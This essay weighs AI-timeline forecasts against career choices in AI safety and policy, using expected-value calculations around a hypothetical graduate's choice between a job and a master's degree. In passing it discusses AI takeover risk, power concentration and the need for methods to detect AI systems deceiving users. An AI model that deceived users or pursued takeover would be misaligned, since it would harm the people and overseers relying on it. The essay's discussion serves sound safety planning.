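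The forecast date depends heavily on the starting point. Kokotajlo treats a speed-up of only 4% as roughly a lower bound for the present. Starting from there, the same calculation takes almost nine doublings, and the date moves to early 2030. All these forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out laws or agreements that might slow it down, which somebody choosing a career also has to allow for.

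### Planning on the whole range

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in 2026, Toby Ord argues that because experts continue to disagree about the timing, most people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of years rather than choose one expert's forecast. Anyone who settles on a narrow range must believe that many equally well-informed people, with insights from other fields, have almost no chance of being right.

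Individual experts are also unsure. In the distribution Ord quotes, Kokotajlo gave 2028 as the most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and 2030 as his median. His 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord forecasts when there will be AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks a policymaker who understood a distribution like this would reasonably conclude that Ord has no idea when such AI will arrive, and he prefers that summary to a single year.

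A single year is also a bad basis for plans. By Ord's reading of the chart, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. Suppose Anna could set up a network of laboratories for testing AI models, ready in January 2033. If she planned on his median of 2030, she would reject the idea as three years too late. But his full distribution gives the network a 37% chance (13% + 24%) of being ready in time. If it would then do three times as much good as her best quick project, its expected value is 3 × 0.37, or about 1.1 times that of the quick project. The network is therefore slightly better, even on the forecast of someone known for early dates.

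Slow projects lose less of their value under Ord's later dates for transformative AI. He gives about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, so a five-year project such as writing a book keeps about 80% of its value. In a July 2026 interview, reported in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), he allowed that the loss could be as large as 50% but said that a project with 10 times the impact would easily make up for it. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

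None of this justifies choosing whichever date is convenient. Ord compares a minister who does so to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because most experts think it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it will probably clear only once the change has begun.

Ord thinks governments and universities should do much more to prepare for early arrival. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond insuring against early arrival and started to bet on it, and so neglect work that takes five years or more. He is not certain, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing.

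If the field is making that bet, it could lose a lot. By 2035 the leading companies, the US government and the supply of advanced chips could all be different, and unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. A treaty that looks hopeless now could become possible. A plan that depends on knowing the right people at today's leading company could be useless by then. People who had spent years warning that the change would come in 2027 might also be ignored.

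### Reasons to favour the early years

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Ord on the forum LessWrong. He accepted that the range is wide but still thought that most people should focus on short timelines. One reason was his forecast of a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. His other reasons could persuade even someone who expects later dates. They concern leverage, which is how much a unit of work changes the outcome in a given scenario.

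Neglectedness is the simplest of them. If Anna writes a good paper on testing in 2027 and AI research is automated in 2028, her paper will be one of few. If automation takes until 2037, thousands of other people will have had ten years to write something better, and governments will probably have noticed the problem for themselves.

Later scenarios also get more work because there is more time before they arrive. Suppose 3,000 people work on AI risk and transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten. If they divide the first five years equally between the two scenarios, each gets 7,500 years of work. The late scenario then gets another 15,000 in the second five years, for a total of 22,500, three times as much as the early one. To give both scenarios the same amount of work, everyone would have to spend the first five years on the early one.

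This assumes that people can postpone work aimed at later years. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that the option to switch favours acting on short timelines, because someone who wrongly prepares for 2028 has time to make another plan, whereas the reverse mistake leaves none. Greenblatt adds that work aimed at early arrival tends to stay useful if AI comes late, more than work aimed at late arrival does if AI comes early. That seems right for research on how to test models, but less convincing for political campaigns that stake their credibility on an early date. AI companies can also use belief in early arrival to justify racing ahead.

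Another advantage of planning for an early change is that Anna can predict more about it. If it comes by 2028, she already knows which companies are likely to build the systems, roughly how they will build them, and who will be in government. Plans for 2040 involve much more guesswork. Greenblatt also expects people to think more practically about a problem that is close.

Finally, he argues that early arrival would be more dangerous, and that people can usually achieve more where the danger is greater. This holds only up to a point. A common assumption is that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as effort increases. If p is the chance of success, a little extra effort then changes it by an amount proportional to

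p(1 − p)

The chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 when the chance of success is 90% or 10%. If early arrival means even odds and late arrival a 90% chance of success, extra effort does almost three times as much good in the early scenario. The reverse is true if early arrival means a 10% chance and late arrival even odds. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed if AI comes soon should therefore plan for it coming later.

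### Reasons to favour later years

Most people in the field are young, so they will have far more influence in 2037 than in 2028. Some work also has to happen in sequence, and adding people at the end cannot speed it up. Ord points out that Giving What We Can has grown to more than 10,000 members in 17 years. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field in which hundreds of people now work. Ord picked these examples because they succeeded, and he does not say how many young organisations and fields failed, but nobody could have built either of these in two years.

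Politics can also be a reason to wait. Delaney notes that people who think the current US administration is unlikely to accept safety rules may expect a later one to be more open to them.

The case for later years is strongest for people who want to improve the futures in which humanity survives. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor use his distinction between surviving and flourishing to examine how each depends on when AI arrives. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is good, and improving that future is worth more if a takeover is unlikely. People arguing about timelines often consider only how much they could reduce takeover risk. Someone might be able to reduce that risk most if AI arrives in 2027, but the future they save might be worth less because events moved too fast for anyone to stop a small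 group from seizing power.

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of the future without a takeover, for three dates at which AI research might become fully automated. They multiplied the probabilities of avoiding four failures: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, bad starting values among those in charge, and later mistakes in reflecting on those values or combining them. For 2027, Taylor's figures are

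0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21

and the full results are:

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

On these estimates, avoiding a takeover is worth 29% to 54% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. For someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035, aiming at 2027 is therefore better only if they could cut the risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in that scenario. The value is lower in the 2045 scenario than in the 2035 one, mainly because MacAskill and Taylor think China is more likely to lead by then, and that power would be more concentrated if it did.

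Taylor's figure for 2045 seems to contain a mistake, as her four published probabilities multiply to 0.16. Using 0.16 reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 on her figures from 93% to about 75%. The error is small compared with the guesswork in the inputs. MacAskill and Taylor mark several of their numbers as "illegible guesses", and say that on a different day they could easily have found that the future is most valuable if AI comes early.

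I would put more weight on their advice on who should aim at which years, because it depends less on those numbers. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably aim at early arrival, because skilled people will then be scarcer than money. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, and by then money might pay for large numbers of AI researchers. People who work on the quality of the future should tentatively aim at ten years or more, because a takeover is less likely if AI comes late, so their work is less likely to be wasted. Greenblatt considers this last point the best argument against his own view, but he doubts that so much of the field's work should go towards better futures, or that such work has more leverage if AI comes late.

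The kind of work matters as much as the experience of the person doing it. Policy work inside AI companies can have an effect almost at once, while recruiting school students or supporting candidates for junior political office takes a decade to have one. Delaney thinks US government policy matters on nearly every timeline, while policy in middle-sized powers matters mostly on medium and long ones. Anna therefore has a stronger reason to start now if her office is in Washington than if it is in Ottawa.

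Two people with the same forecast can therefore reasonably aim at different years. Ord recommends that people specialise in this way so that the field as a whole covers every plausible date. He told Wiblin that people who can achieve something now should continue, and that people with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior post over ten years should not give it up because transformative AI might arrive first.

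### Weighting the years for a master's degree

Trevor Levin combines dates and leverage in one calculation in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, using an example almost identical to Anna's decision. Someone can start an entry-level policy job in January 2027, or take a master's in public policy and start work in January 2029. Levin assumes that the degree makes the person 40% more effective in each year of work through 2036 and makes no difference after that.

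The simplest method is to pick one date, such as the end of 2033, and count the working years before it. There are seven years without the degree and five with it, but those five are each worth 1.4 times as much, so the options tie at 7. Moving the date one year later favors the degree, 8.4 to 8, and moving it one year earlier favors skipping the degree, 6 to 5.6.

Levin follows Ord's advice to use a distribution instead of a single date, but applies it to important decisions rather than technical milestones. The decisions that matter most may come years before or after AI research is automated. Governments have probably made some already, and if humanity survives the first dangerous systems, it will still have to decide what to do with them. Greenblatt, whose forecasts Levin mostly follows, estimates that 15% of these decisions' total importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in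 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036. He expects most of the important decisions to come after September 2028, even though he gives about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by then.

The next step is to multiply each share by the leverage that a person has in that period. Levin sets leverage at 1 for 2029–2036, at 3 for the years before 2029, because fewer people are working on the problem and it is easier to see what to do, and at one third for the years after 2036. The results add up to 103.3, so he divides by that to get percentages again:

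| Period | Share of importance | Leverage | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | ⅓ | 13.3 | 13% |

He calls the outcome "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". The adjustment nearly triples the weight of the two years that a student would miss.

To see what this does to Anna's choice, suppose that she achieves nothing before 2029 if she takes the degree. She then loses everything in the first row and gains a fixed percentage on the second and third rows. The last row is the same whatever she does. Before the leverage adjustment, the degree has to make her at least

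15 ÷ (25 + 20) = 33%

more effective to be worth taking. Levin's assumption of 40% is enough, though only just: the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63 points, and the job scores 15 + 45 = 60. After the adjustment, the degree has to make her

45 ÷ (25 + 20) = 100%

more effective. It still scores 63, but the job now scores 90. Levin compares the choice to a fire, where it is better to arrive at once with a weaker hose.

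### How much depends on the multiplier

The degree first came out three points ahead, then 27 points behind when only the leverage changed. Levin admits that the multipliers may be totally wrong, since they come from median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, but thinks the arguments for higher ratios are about as good as those for lower ones.

Only one of the multipliers matters to the result. Since the degree has no effect after 2036, the figure of one third drops out. If m is the multiplier for the years before 2029, the degree has to make Anna more effective by 15m ÷ 45, or a third of m:

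| Multiplier before 2029 | How much more effective the degree must make her |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 1.2 | 40% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 167% |

A degree that makes her 40% more effective is therefore worth taking only if work before 2029 has less than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. Even if the true ratio were 1.5, half of Levin's figure of 3, the job would still be the better choice.

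We can roughly check the multiplier of 3. The middle of 2027–2028 is five years before the middle of 2029–2036. If one person's contribution shrinks in proportion to the size of the field, and the field grows by 25% a year, early work has 1.25⁵ ≈ 3.1 times the leverage. MacAskill and Taylor give 10–25% as the historical growth rate of the effective altruism community, and at 10% the multiplier is only 1.6. Their point about the value of the future means dividing both figures by 1.29 to 1.54, which leaves 2.0 to 2.4 with fast growth and 1.0 to 1.2 with slow growth. The job is therefore clearly better if growth is fast, and about equal to the other option if growth is slow.

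Other assumptions favour the job too heavily. Levin's multiplier rests on arguments about scenarios in which transformative AI arrives soon, but it applies to every decision before 2029. Some, such as a law passed in 2028, might matter most if AI arrives in 2040, when many other people will have had time to amend the law. If a third of the early importance comes from such decisions, with a leverage of only 1, the 45 points become 10 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 35, and the degree has to make Anna 78% more effective instead of 100%.

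Levin also assumes that a person's impact stays constant, though a new official is rarely as useful as an experienced one. If Anna would be half as effective in her first two years as later, the effect is the same as cutting the multiplier from 3 to 1.5. She might also have some impact while she studies, for example by working in the office during the summer. With the multiplier at 3, though, a degree with a 40% benefit would break even only if she kept up 60% of a full-time official's impact during her studies.

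The end of 2036 is a more important assumption for people who expect AI late. Suppose Anna puts only 5% of the importance before 2029, 20% in 2029–2036 and 75% afterwards, and keeps all of Levin's multipliers. The early years are then worth 15 points and the middle years 20, so the degree still has to make her 75% more effective, which seems strange for someone who thinks that most of the important decisions are more than ten years away. The reason is that the degree stops helping just before most of them. If it helped for the rest of her career, the years after 2036 would add 25 points to what it improves, and the requirement would fall to

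15 ÷ (20 + 25) = 33%

which a 40% benefit meets. On Greenblatt's weights, the same change lowers the requirement only from 100% to 77%. Anna's forecast and the lifetime of the degree together can therefore reverse the answer, even with a multiplier of 3.

Levin's reasoning still leaves room for study. A master's is fairly flexible because it remains useful if the early scenarios do not happen. Research for a distant scenario is a worse bet on this reasoning, since it is less neglected and more likely to rest on wrong guesses about how AI will develop. Levin also suspects that the AI safety field already divides its effort roughly as the adjusted shares imply. Ord is more critical of the field, but neither has a count of who is working on what.

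Anna could also take the job first and the degree in 2029–2030. If the importance of 2029–2032 is spread evenly over those four years, she would lose 12.5 points while studying and gain 13 afterwards (40% of the remaining 32.5). So on Greenblatt's weights, taking the degree later comes out about the same as never taking it. She would be working during the two years that Levin's multiplier makes so valuable, and she would decide about the degree with two more years of evidence on how fast AI is moving.

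## Is it better to start now or to build skills first?

Levin's calculation gives Anna's degree a fixed benefit of 40%. Over a longer period people's abilities can change far more than that, especially from the age of 22. Benjamin Todd built his own advice around this growth when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in May 2026. He sorts the possible futures into three scenarios:

- In the fast scenario, people at the leading AI companies are right, and they have an automated AI researcher within a couple of years. Much more general AI could follow by 2030, or even by 2028 or 2029.
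- In the medium scenario, those people are somewhat too optimistic about bottlenecks. Growth in computing power slows, and the automated researcher arrives in the early 2030s.
- In the slow scenario, current methods run out fairly soon and adding computing power becomes too expensive, so progress could stall for several decades.

In the slow scenario Anna could take the master's, spend ten years in government and still have most of her useful career ahead of her. In the fast one she might graduate just as companies hand their research over to AI.

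Todd reports that some people say everyone should act as if the fast scenario is coming, for much the same reasons as Greenblatt and Delaney. Others point out that a student who has just started college may not have graduated by 2029. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be 10 or 100 times more able to help than a new graduate. So a person's ability to help rises over time while leverage falls, and Todd puts the best year for impact where the two curves cross. He thinks young people should generally aim at the medium scenario, while established people, who have less career capital left to gain, can concentrate on the fast one.

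### Finding the best year

Todd's advice is sensible, but the best year isn't necessarily at the crossing point. Impact is ability multiplied by leverage, so the best year is the one in which that product is highest. The figures below are invented, and their leverage values account for both crowding and the chance that the main decisions have already been made.

| Years from now | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
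|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 1 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| New graduate's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| New graduate's impact | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Senior official's ability | 10 | 10.5 | 11 | 11.2 | 11.3 |
| Senior official's impact | 10 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

The graduate's impact peaks in year four whatever units we use, but the point where the ability and leverage curves cross depends on the units. With both set to 1 today, the curves meet at the start. If we write today's leverage as 3 instead, they cross just after year two, and if we write it as 10, just after year four.

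Whether to wait depends on how fast ability and leverage change in percentage terms. Between years two and four, the graduate's ability doubles and leverage falls by 36%, so waiting multiplies impact by about 1.3. Between years four and six, ability grows by only half and leverage falls by 44%, so waiting multiplies impact by about 0.8. The senior official's ability grows by 5% in the first two years, far too little to offset a 30% fall in leverage, so the official should act now.

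Todd's range of 10 to 100 times is a rough guess, and the case for spending years building skills depends on which end is closer to the truth. If the field grows by 25% a year, crowding alone cuts leverage by a factor of 9.3 in ten years. Suppose there is also an even chance that transformative AI arrives within those ten years. Someone who becomes ten times as able then has about 10 ÷ 9.3 × 0.5 = 0.54 times the impact they could have had by starting now, while someone who becomes a hundred times as able has 5.4 times as much. The hundredfold figure describes people who reach influential posts. If only one entrant in five gets there and the others achieve little, the average gain in ability is about twentyfold, and building skills first yields only about 1.1 times the impact of starting now.

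The peak also answers a narrower question than the one Anna faces, because she will work every year and her total impact is what counts. Let each column in the table stand for two years. If she trains full time for four years, she misses the first two columns and achieves 1.8 + 1.5 + 1.05 = 4.35. Suppose she starts work now instead, and her ability grows more slowly, from 1 to 1.5, 2, 3 and 4. She then achieves

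1 + 1.05 + 0.9 + 0.75 + 0.6 = 4.3

which is practically the same, even though training would have made her twice as able by year four. If the job taught her as quickly as the training, she would achieve 6.75. Anna should therefore ask how much faster she would improve at university than in the office. A job in which an experienced person corrects her drafts every week gives her career capital and direct work together.

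Preparation can also take much less time than a degree. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* recommends that people with some experience spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. It suggests that beginners look for an entry-level job or a fellowship, and build skills for one to three years if they can't get one.

Todd says that people have made dramatic career changes within months. They learn the field's main problems and organisations, then ask people working in it what would best position them to get a job in three months. They apply widely and use any spare time to produce a piece of work to show employers. He acknowledges that many of these jobs are very competitive. Someone who gets no offers can still prepare by spending a year or two learning a useful skill in a start-up, in government or on another cause.

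### Planning for sudden openings

Some people in AI policy want careers to depart further from the usual pattern. A traditional career produces about the same amount of good every year for thirty years or more, so credentials earned early are useful for a long time. They expect most of the impact of an AI policy career to come from a few short windows in which governments are suddenly willing to act. Nobody can predict when these will open, though they think the next one to four years will be critical. They advise staying close to decision-makers, running many small experiments instead of taking one long course, and reconsidering the plan every few months, since officials may come to want a proposal they ignored earlier in the year. They also think a focused newcomer can become a leading expert on a narrow question within a year, because many of the questions are too new for anyone to have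 a long head start.

This advice combines two ideas, that important windows are rare and that they will come soon, but only the second changes how much Anna can expect to lose by studying first. Suppose the windows are equally likely to open in each of the next ten years. A two-year degree makes her miss a fifth of them on average, which is also what she would lose if her impact came steadily. To make up for this, the degree has to make her 25% more effective in the other eight years. Rare windows make her results depend more on luck, but they don't change the average. If the windows all open in the next four years, she misses half of them and has to be twice as effective in the rest.

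Unpredictability is a reason to prefer plans that are easy to interrupt. Anna could suspend a master's course for six months to help if a minister suddenly wanted a testing law, but only if somebody in government knew her well enough to call.

People who give this advice often compare the situation to March 2020, when governments had to respond to COVID-19 within weeks. Some of the people who mattered most had no special preparation. Youyang Gu, an engineer with no background in epidemiology, built a model to forecast deaths, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published its forecasts alongside those of university teams. But many of the greatest successes depended on long preparation. Oxford professors with many years of experience in trials and infectious disease led Britain's RECOVERY trial. It enrolled its first patient about nine days after they drafted the protocol,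 and within three months it found that a cheap steroid saved lives. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health designed a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and the technology behind the vaccine.

The comparison therefore supports keeping both kinds of people ready, and gives no general reason to avoid long training. It is also an imperfect guide to AI. Medicine had experts on pandemics, but nobody has decades of experience governing superintelligent systems, so a newcomer has less to catch up on. Everybody also knew by the end of March 2020 that the crisis had begun, whereas a decisive choice about AI might look like an ordinary contract or a technical appendix until years later.

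Short experiments can be a good use of time even for someone who isn't waiting for a crisis. Suppose each one takes three months and has a 10% chance of revealing a kind of work in which Anna would be twice as effective. Eight experiments in two years give her a

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%

chance of finding at least one, so on average they are worth more than a degree that makes her 40% more effective. If each has only a 5% chance, the total falls to 34% and the degree is slightly better. The experiments can't teach her anything that takes longer than three months to learn, such as how a bill gets from a first draft to a vote.

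### Projects that take five years or more

Ord's essay for Forethought on broad timelines lists work that produces benefits only after several years. The list includes earning a doctorate, writing a book, founding an organisation or a research field, building a movement, doing foundational research, changing career, training students, and rising through the ranks of a large organisation or government.

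Toby Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. There turned out to be enough time, and he often meets people who say the book inspired them to work on the largest risks. He later decided it was too late to write a second book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to plan, sell to a publisher, write, publish and have an effect, so under his AI forecast it keeps about 80% of its value.

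On that basis, a book has to do only 1.25 times as much good as a quick project to be the better choice. But Ord acknowledges that work done now is more neglected, and that this can matter more than the risk of being late. If work now has three times the leverage of work in five years, as Levin assumed for the years before 2029, the book has to do 3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75 times as much good. Still, Ord thinks it is not uncommon for someone's best option to be several times better than their second best.

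A doctorate is a similar case. Suppose someone starts a six-year PhD in January 2027 and does no useful work until they finish in January 2033. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 37% chance that transformative AI arrives after that, while Ord's gives a little under 80%. The table shows how many times more effective the PhD must make them each year to be worthwhile, first if the only drawback is the risk of finishing too late, and then if the value of work also falls by 10% or 20% a year.

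| Forecast | Lateness only | With 10% a year | With 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Kokotajlo | 2.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 |

These figures make doctorates look worse than they are, because a PhD is closer to a junior research job than to six more years of school. Students publish research, and some of it is important. Collin Burns, for example, was in the second year of his doctorate when he and his colleagues published a well-known method for finding out what a language model represents as true. Someone who skipped the PhD would still spend much of the first two years learning the basics elsewhere. Some research jobs also require a doctorate, and if forecasts change, it is easier to leave a PhD program than to get into one.

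Differences in personal fit can easily be as large as the numbers in the table. A student with a supportive supervisor, a relevant topic and a taste for working alone may achieve several times more than one with none of these. This is the best argument for basing the decision to do a PhD mainly on fit and much less on AI timelines. It is most convincing for people unusually well or badly suited to a PhD. For those who would do about equally well either way, timing can decide the matter, so fewer people should start one as forecasts move earlier.

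Simple sums can also make a very strong case for slow preparation. Suppose the fast and medium scenarios are equally likely. Rushing into AI research gives a student 5 units of impact in the fast scenario and 2 in the medium one, while staying at university gives 0 and 50. Then

rushing: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5

staying: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25

Staying remains better until the student is about 91% sure of the fast scenario. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption that someone who starts now learns so little on the job that they achieve only 2 units in the medium scenario. If they learned enough to achieve 40 units, the threshold would fall to 67%. That is still high, but people at the leading companies sometimes express that much confidence.

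### How far the automation of AI research has gone

Todd cited one of those people, Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Clark's newsletter Import AI, argues that AI can already automate writing code, which is a major part of the work. In 2022, the best models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds. By early 2026, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 12 hours.

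More direct evidence came in November 2026 from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

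*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling of overall progress implies that AI has sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress in AI comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better methods. If the growth of training runs hasn't changed, better methods must account for the whole acceleration. When methods contribute between half and two thirds of normal progress, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of 2 to 3. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate at which methods improve is proportional to

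√(labour × computing power for experiments)

so with the same computing power, a speed-up of 2 to 3 in methods takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Since new ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra arrives at very roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

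Cotra says that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment in much the same way and notes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

Progress elsewhere looks less dramatic. Google DeepMind's safety policy sets thresholds for AI that automates or greatly accelerates AI research, and its model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as "not reached". The forecasting company FutureSearch gives about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing a threshold by late 2027. This is weak evidence against rapid progress, because a company can gain a lot from AI without reaching a formal threshold. But it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that every company matches Anthropic.

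The type of task matters too. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to try to answer the central question of a strong but unpublished research paper. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the people who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and newer models may do better, but these results fit METR's finding that the clearest acceleration is on tasks with definite answers.

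In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI made what it calls a first attempt to track automation across all of AI research, dividing the work into over sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. If analysts update such a list regularly, it should show whether automation is spreading from coding to choosing research questions, which a single overall score could hide. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, so someone who delays a career decision until the measurements are clear may wait too long.

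The new evidence should change some forecasts more than others. Ord gave his one-in-five estimate before METR published its assessment. If he raised it to two in five, a book that takes five years would keep 60% of its value instead of 80%. Kokotajlo's forecasts already assumed that AI would speed up AI research, so anyone who starts from them and then halves the remaining time because of METR's report counts much of that acceleration twice.

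### What to leave to later AI systems

If AI soon makes researchers ten times as fast, some work that people could start now will hardly benefit from an early start. Suppose a project takes three years, and AI that speeds it up arrives in two. The time to completion is:

| Effect of AI after two years | Start now | Start in two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 5 years |
| 3.2 times faster | 2.3 years | 2.9 years |
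| 10 times faster | 2.1 years | 2.3 years |

The middle row uses the speed-up that Cotra's simple model gives for research that needs experiments, which is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. In each row, the time saved by starting early is the two-year head start divided by the speed-up. If AI can make a project ten times faster, two years of human work bring the result forward by only about ten weeks.

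That would be a reason to delay many projects if the speed-up were certain. But if AI is equally likely to make a project ten times faster two years from now or not to help, starting now finishes it 1.1 years sooner on average than waiting those two years. People may also need the result before the AI arrives. For example, a method for telling whether an AI system is deceiving its users is much more useful before companies let such systems run safety research.

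For this reason, research on how to trust AI is the hardest kind to leave to AI. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, expects that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Tom Reed reports that Irving thinks AI companies' plans for keeping their systems safe might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working once systems go from human-level to superhuman. Irving wants to slow development and pursue a much broader range of safety research in the meantime. He is most uncertain about whether AI will stay much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check than at "fuzzy" tasks that need judgement and long-term planning. If it does, later systems could write the code for safety experiments well before anyone could rely on them to choose the right experiments.

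Other work needs people's consent, which AI can't speed up much. A legislature has to debate a testing law, and a company has to agree to let outsiders examine its models. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, from Forethought, proposes an independent organisation that would test the character of AI systems and hold developers to their own published standards. AI could run most of the tests, but companies and governments would take the findings seriously only if they had learned to trust the organisation, so somebody has to start it early. Forethought is also very interested in automating its own kind of research, on the big strategic questions about the future. That research requires persuading fewer people, but its answers are hard to check.

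Someone also has to make sure that later AI systems work on the right problems. If Anna's office has no secure access to advanced models, no budget for computing power and nobody who can check the results, it won't benefit much when AI can analyse a thousand pages of test data overnight. Setting these things up is slow and unglamorous, and a junior official could do much of it.

The same distinction applies to career capital. Spending two years becoming a competent programmer is risky when AI already writes much of the code, whatever happens to programmers' wages. The ability to notice that an AI-written analysis answers the wrong question should stay useful for longer. So should a reputation for keeping confidences, because colleagues have to observe it over time. The statistics exercises in Anna's master's course may lose value quickly, but her connections to classmates who later run other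 departments probably won't. However, people have usually developed good judgement by doing the routine work that AI now takes over, and nobody has yet shown a reliable way to develop it without that work.

### Why the same forecast can lead to different choices

Suppose four people accept the same forecast, and leverage falls by 20% a year because of crowding. Each year there is also an 8% chance that the main decisions will be over. Waiting a year then leaves 0.8 × 0.92 = 74% of a project's expected value, so waiting is worthwhile only if the person becomes at least 36% better at the project in that year.

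A graduate like Anna might improve that fast for a year or two, but a 50-year-old regulator almost certainly won't. A doctoral student with six months left gives up little by finishing and would lose the credential by leaving, whereas someone about to start the same PhD faces the full six years. A hospital administrator who could run a safety organisation's operations next month already has the skills the job needs. A change in the forecast could alter any of these decisions, but these people can't decide from the forecast alone.

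Graduates' choices also affect one another. If every capable graduate takes a job in 2027, then in 2033 the field will have many people with similar junior experience and few with deep knowledge of law, security or foreign policy. Research organisations already have more promising junior applicants than their senior staff can supervise, so the next graduate who spends several years gaining the expertise to supervise others may add more than another new recruit. If nearly everybody chose to study, another recruit might add more. The field can use both, and it makes sense for the people who learn fastest at university to study and for those with the best job offers to work.

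Before she replies to either offer, Anna could ask the last two people who held the government job what they were doing after a year, and ask recent graduates of the master's course what they can do now that they couldn't do before. If the former officials were drafting rules with an experienced colleague, the job would probably teach her much of what the master's would. If they were still booking meeting rooms, she could spend two years there, have little impact before 2029, and come out not much more capable.

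## What happens to personal ambition if AI replaces most work?

Anna expects to gain influence by becoming a better official, as officials before her have. That would no longer work if AI could do an official's work better and more cheaply. Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that most people would then lose their main way of changing the world, and that society might stop changing. Laine also published the essay on Substack as *Capital, AGI, and human ambition*.

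### How a society could become static

Laine uses "capital" to mean both the things people build for use in production, such as factories and data centres, and the money that pays for them. He supposes that AI can do nearly every job better, faster or more cheaply than people, so that human work has almost no market value.

Money would then buy results more easily. A billionaire who wants brilliant engineers today has to find them, recognise their talent and offer them something they care about, which often isn't money. With AI, a company could run thousands of copies of one brilliant AI engineer, and they would work on anything. Laine contrasts this with Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which fell far behind SpaceX despite having, he says, much better funding for most of its history. In the comments on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, one reader replies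 that SpaceX never had less money. Another points out that companies with a hundred times the capital don't reliably beat start-ups, and asks why that would change. On Laine's account, start-ups win through a few exceptional people, and AI would let rich companies buy as many exceptional workers as they liked.

People who start without money or connections usually rise through their work, and that route would close. A venture capital fund could launch hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders. Laine also expects AI to make it harder for outsiders to succeed in science, writing, politics, war and religion. Politics might change least, because most voters will probably still want human leaders.

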